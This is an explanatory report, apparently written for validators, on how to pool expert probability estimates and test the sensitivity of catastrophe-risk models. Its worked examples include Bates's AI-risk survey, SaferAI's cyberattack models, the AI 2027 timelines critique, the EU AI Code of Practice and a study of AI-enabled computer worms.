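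Extremising is the most dangerous rule to carry over, because it pushes probabilities away from 50%, which is rarely the right starting point for a catastrophe. If the base rate is 0.1% and two experts have each found separate evidence that raises the probability to 1%, their combined evidence justifies about 9%. Extremising by squaring the pooled odds instead lowers the estimate to about 0.01%, which is 900 times too low. An analyst could extremise away from the base rate instead, but the experts also disagree about the base rate for AI catastrophe.

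### Averaging ranges

When experts give a range as well as a best guess, the analyst must also choose how to combine the ranges. Averaging their ends is quick, but *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) calls it "a very common and rather severe mistake". In its example, one expert's 90% range runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives a range from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's and contains nothing that either considered likely. Averaging the distributions instead puts half the probability around each expert's range.

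The difference also affects best guesses. If two experts have lognormal distributions of the same shape with medians of 1 and 9, the average of the medians is 5, but the median of the averaged distribution is 3. In the seed-question studies, the median of the averaged distribution was closer to the truth on average, though Cooke and colleagues note that the results varied widely between quantities.

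Those studies concerned measurable quantities, but the argument about ranges also applies to unprecedented events. If one grid expert expects 8 to 12 successes in 4,000 attempts and another expects 0.5 to 1.5, averaging the endpoints gives 4.25 to 6.75. A model that used this range would assign a high probability to values that neither expert expects.

### Where a figure of 1.6% came from

The best-known low estimate of AI risk from a survey is the 1.6% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI in Bates's essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, and it is low mostly because of the pooling method. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in the subject for probabilities on a version of Carlsmith's premises, then ran 5,000 simulations. Each simulation picked a respondent at random for each premise, took that person's answer, and multiplied the answers together. Bates combined the 5,000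 products with the log-odds pool and got 1.6%.

Applying the log-odds pool to each premise first and then multiplying gave 18.7%. The pooling rule and the answers were the same, so the nearly twelvefold difference came from the order of the two operations.

A smaller case shows why. Suppose two people give the first premise 1% and 99%, and both give the second 50%. Pooling each premise first gives 50% for both, and a product of 25%. Multiplying first gives totals of 0.5% and 49.5%, which pool to 6.6%. The 99% cancels out the 1% when the premise is pooled on its own, but not after multiplying, because the 1% divides the total by 100 while the 99% barely changes it. Bates argues that people who multiply their central estimates overlook this, and that it matters more when the answers span more orders of magnitude.

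The arithmetic is right, but readers of the essay objected to both of the choices behind the headline figure. One choice was to pool the simulated results in log-odds. If each simulation represents a world we might be in, the overall probability is the ordinary average of the risk across those worlds. The risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the simulations, and those alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to that average, which is more than the headline figure for all the simulations.

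The other was mixing different people's answers. If one person gives each of six steps a 10% probability and another gives each 99%, their overall probabilities are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Simulations that choose between the two at random for each step average only 2.6%, because most runs use 10% for some steps and 99% for others, a combination neither person believes. Bates found fairly weak correlations between real respondents' answers and considered the mixing acceptable.

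In reply to these readers, Bates also multiplied each respondent's own answers together, so the effects of the two choices can be separated.

| | Log-odds pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing different people's answers | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| Keeping each person's answers together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

The rows are not quite comparable because a few answers are missing. Most of the difference between 17.3% and 1.6% comes from the pooling rule. Mixing the answers has a smaller effect, though it nearly halves the result under the linear pool.

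The headline figure of 1.6% was also sensitive to extreme answers. It rose to about 7% when Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each premise. Almost every respondent had put the overall risk above 1.6% when asked directly. A pooled figure can be better than the individual opinions behind it, but when it is higher or lower than nearly all of them, the validator should find out which step of the calculation caused the difference.

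In defence, Bates argues that the spread matters more than any average. About half the simulations had a risk below 3%, and around 5% had a risk of at least 50%. Bates compares this to buying a house with a 10% annual risk of fire, then learning that houses wired by one bad electrician have a 50% risk and all others 1%. The sensible response is to find out who did the wiring. But the simulations measure how much respondents disagree, not how much the risk varies between possible worlds. If all 42 respondents had said 50% for a premise because each thought it equally likely to be almost certain or almost impossible, the simulations would have shown no spread for that premise.

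### One expert at a time

SaferAI's cyberattack models avoid mixing different experts' answers within a simulation run. For each run, Murray and colleagues pick one expert at random, with equal probability, and use only that expert's answers. Over many runs, this produces an average of the experts' distributions for total risk, so its mean is the linear pool of the experts' own expected losses. Murray and colleagues also reject averaging the experts' best guesses. They treat these as most likely values, and an average of most likely values doesn't correspond to any useful feature of the combined distribution.

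The main advantage is that each run uses a set of beliefs that somebody holds. Averaging each step first can make the total too high or much too low. For example, the two Carlsmith reviewers who arrived at about 2% disagreed sharply on the first and fourth premises. Wallace gave them 10% and 95%, and the software engineer gave them 90% and 10%. Each reviewer's pair multiplies to about 9%. Averaging the premises first gives 50% and 52.5%, which multiply to 26%, nearly three times either reviewer's figure.

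The method has the same weakness as the linear pool. If eight experts' answers imply an expected loss of $50 million a year and the ninth's imply $5 billion, the average is $600 million, and the ninth expert accounts for 93% of it. Something similar seems to have happened in the ransomware model, where the mean of the human experts' total risk was higher than three-quarters of the simulated values. A few very high draws evidently raised the mean, though they could have come from one expert's wide ranges as easily as from one expert's high guesses.

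Drawing from one expert at a time also requires every expert to estimate every parameter. If only two people on a panel understand how grid operators restore power, most runs will use a guess for that step. Averaging each parameter separately would let the modellers rely on those two for that step, but it would also combine estimates based on incompatible beliefs. As a compromise, the whole panel could adopt the specialists' estimate for that step and supply their own for the rest.

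The choice of method is easy to miss in the documentation. For simulated experts, Murray and colleagues describe taking a simple arithmetic mean of the five estimates instead. A validator should ask which method produced each published figure, since the two can give different totals from the same answers.

### Recomputing the result

The validator can repeat the pooling in an afternoon, given each expert's individual answers. The first step is to decide which pooling rules are defensible for this panel, preferably before looking at the results. Averaging the ends of ranges isn't defensible, and extremising is defensible only if the same sort of panel has a record of underconfidence on similar questions. For most AI panels, that leaves the linear pool, the median and the log-odds pool, each applied to the experts' own totals. If the model is used to calculate an expected loss, the linear pool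 is probably the best default, because a decision-maker who can't tell which expert is right faces the average of their risks. But a result that holds under only one of the three rules depends on the choice of rule as much as on the experts' answers.

Next, the validator recomputes the result without each expert in turn and notes whose removal changes it most under each rule. This shows whose reasons to read first, but it doesn't justify removing anyone from the panel. In the five-expert panel, the validator would start with the expert who gave 50% under the linear pool and the one who gave 0.001% under the log-odds pool. If the 50% expert has a detailed argument and the 0.001% expert wrote "seems very unlikely", the linear result deserves more confidence. If the 0.001% expert has the detailed argument instead, the log-odds result does.

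If the answers fall into two clusters, as they often do when superforecasters and AI specialists answer the same question, the validator should ask for separate results for each cluster. For the project that brought together camps at 25% and 0.1%, weighting the camps equally gives 12.6% under the linear pool and 1.8% under the log-odds pool, and neither figure matches either camp's opinion. The pooled figure also depends on who agreed to take part. The log-odds pool gives 4.6% with two worried experts for every sceptic, and 0.7% with the proportions reversed.

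Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about competing risk models, where a wide gap between results helps identify the assumptions that matter most. They also suggest averaging across models, as weather forecasters do, with weights that reflect how well each model predicts. Forecasters can calculate those weights because they see the weather the next day. For AI catastrophe, the weights would be another judgment, so the separate results should be reported alongside any average.

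Finally, the validator asks whether the modellers chose their rule before seeing the experts' answers. With a limit of 1%, the five-expert panel fails under the linear pool and passes under the log-odds pool, and a modeller who has seen the answers could reasonably defend either. A dated analysis plan that names the rule, the weights and the treatment of zeros would settle this. If there is no such plan, the modellers should publish the experts' individual answers and the results under all the defensible rules, so that readers can check how the choice affects the result.

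## Finding which judgments drive the result

Even after pooling the experts' answers, a validator may have dozens of inputs and time to question only a few. Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs or assumptions change, and so shows where that time would be best spent.

### One input at a time

A hypothetical model of AI-assisted attacks on water utilities multiplies attempts per year by the success rate and by the escalation rate, which is the share of successful attacks that turn into a catastrophe. The best guesses give 20 × 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.002 catastrophes a year, below the regulator's limit of 0.01.

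The simplest test moves one input across its range while the others stay at their best guesses.

| Input | Best guess | Range | Annual figure across the range | Value that reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 20 | 5 to 80 | 0.0005 to 0.008 | 100 |
| Success rate | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.15 | 0.0004 to 0.006 | 0.25 |
| Escalation rate | 0.002 | 0.0001 to 0.02 | 0.0001 to 0.02 | 0.01 |

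Each break-even value in the last column is five times the best guess, because the model multiplies its inputs and the starting figure is a fifth of the limit. Only the escalation rate's range includes its break-even value, so the validator should challenge that input first.

The validator can also use the break-even value to ask the experts why they think fewer than 1 in 100 successful attacks would escalate, which is easier to answer than why the probability is exactly 0.002. About 300 comparable, independent successful attacks without a catastrophe would be good evidence that the rate is below 1 in 100.

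This test doesn't show what happens when several inputs are wrong at once. With 50 attempts a year and a success rate of 0.1, both well inside their ranges, the figure reaches the limit even if the escalation rate is as expected.

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa used a model with eight parameters to forecast when AI systems will do 99% of the work of AI research and development. He varied each parameter in turn while drawing the others at random from their ranges. The forecast depended most on how quickly further software improvements become harder to find and on how much more capable AI has to become to automate more of the work. Kwa concluded that a date after 2036 would require high values of both parameters.

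The problem grows with the number of inputs. If each combination of inputs is a point in a cube with one dimension per input and the best guesses at the centre, one-at-a-time tests never leave the ball that touches the middle of each face. With three inputs, the ball fills about half the cube. With ten, the number in SaferAI's ransomware model, it fills 0.25%. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) compares the method to testing a scaffold made of several ladders by shaking one ladder at a time.

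### Moving every input at once

A Monte Carlo simulation instead varies all the inputs together. Suppose every value in each range of the water model is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, and the inputs are independent. The annual figure then exceeds the limit in about 13% of draws. If the escalation rate stays at its best guess and only the other two inputs vary, the figure still exceeds the limit in about 5% of draws. The average figure is 0.0053, more than two and a half times the best-guess figure, because a few very high draws pull it up.

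Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', divide the variance of the output among the inputs. If Y is the output and X one of the inputs, the first-order index is

Var(E[Y given X]) / Var(Y)

The first-order Sobol index of an input X is the share of the variance in the model's output that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the true value of X. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if the analyst learned the true value of every input except X.

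| Input | First-order index | Total index | First-order index on a logarithmic scale | Borgonovo's delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10% | 43% | 18% | 0.1 |
| Success rate | 10% | 42% | 17% | 0.1 |
| Escalation rate | 30% | 74% | 65% | 0.4 |

The first-order indices add up to only about half the variance. The rest comes from interactions between inputs, because a high escalation rate does more harm when there are also many attempts. On a logarithmic scale, multiplication becomes addition, so the interactions disappear and the escalation rate's share rises from 30% to 65%. Both percentages are correct, so a validator who reads that one input "explains 65% of the uncertainty" should find out which scale the modellers used. A regulator who limits the expected loss needs the share on the ordinary scale.

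Variance is also a poor summary of a lopsided distribution, because a few extreme draws can account for most of it. Emanuele Borgonovo's delta compares whole distributions instead. The analyst fixes an input at one value, plots the distribution of the output, and measures the area between that curve and the original curve. Delta is half that area, averaged over all the values the input might take. It is 0 if learning the input's value would leave the output distribution unchanged, and it can't exceed 1. Putting the output on a logarithmic scale doesn't change it. But delta counts changes anywhere in the distribution, so an input can have a high delta even if it only shifts results far below the limit, where no decision depends on them.

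### What drives risk in SaferAI's models

Murray and colleagues calculated Borgonovo's delta for the four main factors in their nine cyberattack models (attackers, attempts, success and damage). All four contributed to the uncertainty in total risk to a similar degree, so a validator could not expect to resolve it by correcting a single estimate.

The result deserves some caution. Eight of the nine models rely on simulated experts, whose ranges are often narrow, so delta partly measures where a language model happened to express doubt. The chance of success also combines many attack steps, so it could hide a very uncertain one. To save the experts' time, the researchers didn't ask how AI would affect steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. This shortcut is reasonable because AI can raise such a step's chance of success by at most 18% in relative terms, but three of these steps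 together could raise the overall chance by as much as 63%.

The same researchers also asked which factors account for the increase in risk that AI causes. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Suppose that AI raises attempts on water utilities from 10 a year to 20 and the success rate from 0.04 to 0.05, but does not change the escalation rate. The annual figure rises from 0.0008 to 0.002. Attempts account for 0.0008 of this increase if the analyst changes them first, and 0.0010 if the analyst changes the success rate first. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, which attributes 75% of the increase to attempts and 25% to the success rate.

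Murray and colleagues work with logarithms, so the order makes no difference. Each factor's credit is the logarithm of the ratio by which it grew, which gives shares of 76% and 24% here.

The escalation rate has a share of zero, although it is by far the most uncertain input. The shares are useful to a company choosing safeguards, because they show what AI changes, but a validator who used them to decide which estimates to challenge would skip the escalation rate, which matters most.

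In SaferAI's models, a factor that was crucial to the increase in risk in one scenario could be insignificant in another, or even reduce the risk. A validator therefore can't assume that the estimates worth challenging in a ransomware model are also the ones to challenge in an espionage model. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest driver. The simulated experts reasoned that more attempts would raise the chance of being caught and would need infrastructure that attackers lack.

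Readers also need the size of the increase to interpret the published shares, because Murray and colleagues scale the shares so that their absolute values add up to 100% in every scenario. If AI raised one factor by 1% and changed nothing else, that factor would get the full 100%.

### The chance that the model is wrong

None of these methods tests whether the model multiplies the right things, or whether it leaves out a route to catastrophe.

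Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the validator thinks the water model is 95% likely to be sound, and would put the annual risk at 5% if it isn't. The combined annual risk is 0.95 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0044, or 0.44%. That is more than double the original 0.2%, and 57% of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong. Even if the experts proved that successful attacks never escalate in the way the model describes, that part of the risk, 0.25%, would remain.

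The formula needs two new judgments. One is the chance of a flaw, and past mistakes provide some evidence about it. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. They treat this as a lower bound because many flawed papers are never retracted. Checks of a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Audits of working spreadsheets found error rates of around 88%. These figures differ largely because they count different things, from misplaced digits to fatal mistakes, and none of them concerns AI. The validator can narrow the question by asking separately about the background theory, the model and the calculations.

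Long arguments also have more places to go wrong. Before physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory switched on a new particle collider, a safety analysis put the chance of destroying the Earth below 2 in a billion for each year of operation. The analysis had around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a real flaw. The analysis had partly relied on the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but any living observer would find that the Earth had survived, however common such disasters were. Their corrected estimate was lower than the original, so correcting a flaw doesn't always raise the estimated risk.

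The risk if the model is wrong is much harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to use. The validator could ask what an informed person would believe without the model, perhaps using direct forecasts or another team's separately built model. Since no record supports any particular value, the validator should try several.

| Chance that the model is wrong | Total if the risk is then 1% | Total if it is 5% | Total if it is 20% |
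|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.21% | 0.25% | 0.40% |
| 5% | 0.24% | 0.44% | 1.19% |
| 20% | 0.36% | 1.16% | 4.16% |

One objection is that a flawed model could overstate the risk as easily as understate it. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher. This is convincing for an estimate of 2 in a billion but less so for 0.2%. If the water model is wrong because it ignores how quickly engineers can switch to another supply, the true risk may be well below 0.2%. The 5% therefore has to be justified separately.

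A second, independent model reduces the problem. If each model has a 5% chance of being wrong and both give 0.2%, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%, and the total falls to about 0.21%. But two teams that consulted the same experts, or started from the same list of attacks, haven't produced independent models.

### When the shape of a curve matters most

Some forecasts depend more on the shape of a curve than on any number an expert estimates. In one illustration, titotal takes a curve fitted to the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and extends it to the whole human population, which gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction over 50 years. If the curve bent very slightly downwards beyond the data, the estimated chance would be at least a thousand times smaller.

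The best-documented case in AI forecasting concerns AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 in the scenario, and the group published a quantitative model with it to show that this date was plausible. Two months later, titotal (2025) examined the model's equations and code in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*.

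The model forecast when AI would match a company's best programmers while working far faster and more cheaply. It extrapolated AI's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI system completes 80% of the time. The horizon started at 15 minutes and first doubled in 4.5 months. In one version, to which the forecasters gave a little under half the weight, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is then

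4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts. As titotal noted, it could start at a nanosecond and still pass any threshold before the end of 2029. The 10% matters much more than the starting point. With 5%, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, and with 20%, after 22.5. The original model treated the 10% as certain, so an analysis that varied only the inputs with ranges would not have tested it.

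Next, titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to the 11 available data points. The curves fitted about equally well, but one became infinite by 2030 and the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date. Six curves, none of which titotal endorsed, put the arrival of superhuman programming anywhere from mid-2026 to never.

One of the forecasters' own sensitivity tests was also of little use. They had assumed that scores on a research benchmark would eventually level off at 2.0, and they reported that the forecast hardly changed when they tried 1.75 and 2.25 instead. But they were forecasting when AI would reach a score of 1.5, which is below all three ceilings. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never have reached it. They have since clarified that their claim applied only to the values they tested.

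In its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project agrees that many curves fit the data but rejects most of the criticism. It argues that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. It also expects planning skills to carry over from one long task to another, so later doublings should be easier. To the point about the nanosecond, it replies that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the pace depends on how capable AI already is.

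That is a fair answer about the starting point, but the date still depends on the curve. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, later judged how hard successive doublings would be, without seeing what his answers implied. His comparison of tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, while his comparison of weeks with years implied about 30% less. Applied to the whole curve with the same first doubling time, the 7% rate would give a wait of 64 months and the 30% rate a wait of 15 months.

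The critique changed the model. When titotal ran it backwards, it implied that AI research was already 66% faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools sped it up by 3% to 30%. The cause was a coding error. Halfway to superhuman programming, the code multiplied the speed of research by 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. Fixing that alone delayed the median arrival date by nine months. All the corrections, including those prompted by a second critic, Peter Johnson, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The AI Futures Project paid each critic $500. This was effective challenge by the bank regulators' definition, and its results are much easier to trace than those of the reviews of Carlsmith's report.

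The technology's arrival date remained unsettled. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought the time horizon was doubling faster. The date also still depended on the shape of the time-horizon curve. METR found that in the group's newer model, which has 33 parameters, changing only the parameter that controls how doublings speed up could move the date from 2028 to 2049. Kwa left time horizons out of his own model because of this sensitivity.

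The episode also bears on the 5% chance of a flaw in the water model. The AI Futures Project mentions an earlier model of AI progress in which correcting one error moved the median from about 2040 to about 2030. People discuss these two models because they contained errors, so the examples can't establish an error rate, but they make 5% look too low for any new model that outsiders haven't checked.

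### Auditing the assumptions

Saltelli and colleagues propose sensitivity auditing, a broader check for models that inform policy. They worry that people use mathematics to confuse others, as a priest uses Latin to confuse a parishioner in Alessandro Manzoni's novel *The Betrothed*, the source of "Latinorum" in their title.

Under the seven rules of sensitivity auditing, an auditor checks whether anyone is using the model mainly to persuade, looks for hidden assumptions, and looks for uncertainty that has been understated or exaggerated. The auditor should also find the sensitive assumptions before critics do, insist that outsiders can reproduce the results, and ask whether the model answers the right question. The last rule is to vary all the assumptions at once and see how one key result changes.

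One audit examined a Dutch estimate that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year, out of about 110. The auditors identified 35 assumptions. Workshop participants ranked them by influence, then graded how well each was supported (its "pedigree"). The most influential assumptions had the weakest support. The assumption that the lines cause leukaemia at all ranked first, and the government had asked the modellers to take it for granted. Many of the most doubtful assumptions were hidden in figures that the modellers had borrowed from other fields.

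Varying the Dutch model's inputs, over any range, would not have revealed this. A validator of the water model could start the same way, by writing down the assumptions behind the multiplication, for instance that every success is equally likely to escalate and that an attack on one utility doesn't help with the next. The validator should first examine assumptions that have strong influence and weak support, even if they have no number attached.

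Saltelli and colleagues also quote the economist Edward Leamer's standard that a conclusion is sturdy only if the range of assumptions is wide enough to be credible and the resulting range of answers is narrow enough to be useful. The water model fails this test because its annual figure is 0.000005 with every input at its lowest value and 0.24, or 48,000 times as large, with every input at its highest. Modellers who get such a wide range of answers may be tempted to narrow the input ranges until the output looks informative, so the validator should ask whether anyone did this after seeing the results.

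### Ranges that are too narrow

Ranges can also be too narrow even when no one has trimmed them. Saltelli and colleagues describe this happening at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site of a US nuclear waste store. The safety model combined 286 smaller models and assumed that water seeped through the rock at 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year. Investigators then found chlorine at the depth of the store in a form that came from atmospheric bomb tests. This suggested that water was moving at about 3 metres a year, 3,000 times the top of the range. The modellers had treated the rock as uniform when it had cracks, and they would not have found the problem by varying the seepage rate within their range, however carefully they did it.

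Experts who score badly on seed questions typically make a milder form of this mistake. Suppose the experts' 90% ranges in the water model contain the truth only 60% of the time, like those of the severely overconfident expert in Cooke's simulations. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, ranges that did contain the truth 90% of the time would be nearly twice as wide on that scale. The upper end would rise from 80 to about 300 for attempts, and from 0.15 to about 0.43 for the success rate. Both exceed the break-even values of 100 and 0.25, so any of the three inputs could cross the limit alone.

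The original ranking, which singled out the escalation rate, was therefore only as good as the ranges behind it. The number of attempts comes closest to its break-even value, which is just 25% above the top of the range. The break-even values don't depend on the ranges, but each one depends on the best guesses for the other inputs. If the escalation rate were 0.004, for example, the break-even value for attempts would be 50 a year. A validator can show these values to the experts and ask what would have to happen for attackers to make 100 attempts in a year. If someone can describe a plausible way, such as a cheap AI agent that runs attacks unattended, the range was too narrow.

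## Deciding what the number may be used for

A validator who finds that an expert's range is too narrow, or that the result depends on the pooling rule, still has to say whether anyone may use the model. A single verdict of "valid" or "invalid" is a poor answer, because a defect that rules out one use can be harmless in another.

### One model, different verdicts

People mostly use catastrophe models to compare safeguards, argue that a risk deserves attention, or show that a risk is below a limit. Jackson and colleagues point out that these uses need different kinds of evidence, so a model can be good enough for one but not another.

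Comparing safeguards is often the least demanding. Suppose two teams model attacks on the electricity grid and get these expected annual losses:

| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| No new safeguard | $500 million | $50 million |
| Stricter checks on users of the AI system | $250 million | $30 million |
| Faster restoration of power | $400 million | $42 million |

The totals differ tenfold, but both teams find that checking users helps more than restoring power faster. Jackson and colleagues regard this kind of agreement as a good sign and suggest it may matter more for decisions than accurate totals. But the agreement doesn't show whether a safeguard is worth its price. User checks that cost $60 million a year would be well worth it by the first team's figures but a waste of money by the second's. And if neither model includes attacks through a supplier's software, both will show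 no benefit from inspecting suppliers.

Modellers need only a credible lower bound to argue that a risk deserves attention. Participants in the AI risk workshop thought that many current models give lower bounds, because each covers a small selection of scenarios and adding more could only raise the total. This holds only if the estimates for the included scenarios aren't too high. If they are ten times too high, the total may exceed the true risk despite the omitted scenarios. A validator reviewing a model for this purpose should therefore look hardest for overestimates.

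Showing that a risk is below a limit is much harder, and a lower bound can't do it. If 1 in 4,000 serious attempts on the grid succeeds by the modeled routes, the expected loss from those routes is $50 million a year, half the regulator's limit. But the total risk is below the limit only if routes outside the model add less than another 1 in 4,000 to each attempt's chance of success. Jackson and colleagues note that no objective standard exists for how many scenarios are enough, even in cybersecurity, where lists of attack methods are relatively mature.

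For this use, the modellers need an upper bound, with high but defensible inputs and allowances for missing routes to catastrophe and for mistakes in the model. Some safe systems will fail a test based on this bound. A regulator who finds the test too strict can raise the limit or ask for other evidence, but shouldn't treat a central estimate as an upper bound.

### What the EU Code asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) presents a voluntary way to show compliance. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview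 of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission was due to begin enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states in its opening that following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

The Code's safety chapter, available in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), requires companies to model how each systemic risk could cause harm and to estimate its probability and severity. Their methods must be at least "state-of-the-art", but Jackson and colleagues observe that nobody agrees on what the state of the art in risk modelling is. The estimate doesn't have to be a number, and one of the Code's examples is "moderate". Companies may consult expert panels, and may use surveys and pooled forecasts to predict when they will reach the next level of dangerous capability.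 The measures that allow this contain no rules for choosing or questioning the experts.

Companies also set their own criteria for acceptable risk. They must normally define these by what the AI model can do, and may add risk estimates. They must also allow a safety margin for uncertainty, taking into account factors such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Catastrophes have no such history, so the margin is another judgment. A validator should ask how large it is and why.

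The most useful requirement for a validator is that each company must send the EU's AI Office a report justifying its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and listing the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. If one of those conditions occurs, the company must update the report. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

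The Code is weaker on outside review of the estimates. Independent evaluators must test the AI model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. The appendix on these evaluators doesn't mention risk estimates. An outside laboratory could therefore confirm that an AI system can break into a control network without anyone outside the company examining the 1 in 400 estimate used to turn that finding into a risk. This gap is partly filled by a requirement that the board receive assurance, from outside the company "as appropriate", that the company's risk processes are adequate. The AI Office also receives the modelling results and could challenge them itself.

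### A worm study with a modest claim

Halstead and Righetti (2026) say clearly what their model of computer worms can support. Their paper, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published by the non-profit research group the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), studies programs that copy themselves from computer to computer and destroy or encrypt data. They estimate that the two worst recent cases, WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, cost about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively. Both worms relied on tools leaked from the US National Security Agency. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the main obstacle for would-be attackers is obtaining an "elite exploit", a way into widely used software that needs no user action and gives the attacker extensive control.

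They then asked what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such an exploit in three months of full-time work. Their model has five classes of attacker, from lone hackers to leading states. For each class i, they multiply the probability that it could launch a worm by the probability that at least one member would want to, which gives pᵢ. The expected damage from the first major worm of the year is

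[1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)] × damage per attack

The authors supplied their own damage figures and surveyed other people about the probabilities. Of the 33 people they invited, 13 superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts answered in the first wave. Only four experts answered in the second. The authors had picked experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had already commented on drafts, and respondents had no chance to discuss their answers. The authors did test the wording in two trial rounds. They also withheld their own estimates to avoid anchoring respondents, but now think it would be better to share them. The IDEA protocol would let them share their estimates and still avoid anchoring, because respondents first answer privately.

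With AI help of this kind, expected damage in the model rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The respondents also estimated the risk directly. The median expert's probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 rose to 41%, about 3.5 times the figure without further AI progress. The median superforecaster's rose to 15%, about three times the figure without that progress. The median expert's estimate of total damage from all such worms rose from $15 billion to $67 billion, and the median superforecaster's rose from $10 billion to $33 billion.

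Halstead and Righetti find the two starting figures, $15 billion and $10 billion, implausible because the record since 2009 suggests about $1 billion a year. A validator could question that reasoning. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in 2026, which alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected total. If the chance were 0.1% every year, there would be a 98% chance of no such disaster between 2009 and 2025, so the historical average can't refute that forecast. A better reason for doubt is Halstead and Righetti's own estimate that worst-case versions of the 2017 worms would have cost around $100 billion.

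The study's conclusion doesn't depend on who is right about this. Halstead and Righetti claim only a prima facie case, one that stands until rebutted, for AI companies to test for this capability and consider safeguards if it appears. Even if the respondents' totals are ten times too high, the increase caused by AI would be $5.2 billion a year by the median expert's figures and $2.3 billion by the median superforecaster's, which is still ample reason to run some tests.

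The same numbers couldn't show that damage from worms will stay below a limit, because the model covers only the first major worm of the year and one way of making it. They also don't give a reliable ranking of safeguards. The median respondents thought that keeping the AI model proprietary and training it to refuse dangerous requests would reduce the risk compared with releasing it openly and without restrictions, as would giving defenders a four-month head start. But respondents disagreed widely about the size of both effects, so the numbers support paying attention to the risk more strongly than they support comparing the safeguards.

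There are already reasons to reopen the study. The median expert expected AI to provide this much help in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. In 2026 Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which was much better at developing exploits than earlier models. Halstead and Righetti don't think their threshold has been met, because no version without strong safeguards was public when they wrote. But they say both dates now look conservative. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes working worms that devise a different attack for each target. Such worms may let attackers do without an elite exploit.

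### Whether such numbers belong in policy

Some critics would reject even cautious uses when the harm is human extinction. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a probability can't serve as one unless somebody can say where it came from.

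The number could come from similar past cases. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might change by 20% depending on which other drivers it uses for comparison, which is tolerable. For extinction caused by AI, the possible comparisons include animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, and Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from these about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent system.

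A probability could also come from a theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how the frequency of impacts falls with size. Nobody has a comparable theory that connects small AI accidents to large ones.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgment. A good record might be a reason to trust it, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record can't be used to tell whether someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never reports anything below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each would have to make around a hundred million forecasts before we could be 95% sure that the one without this floor had the better logarithmic score.

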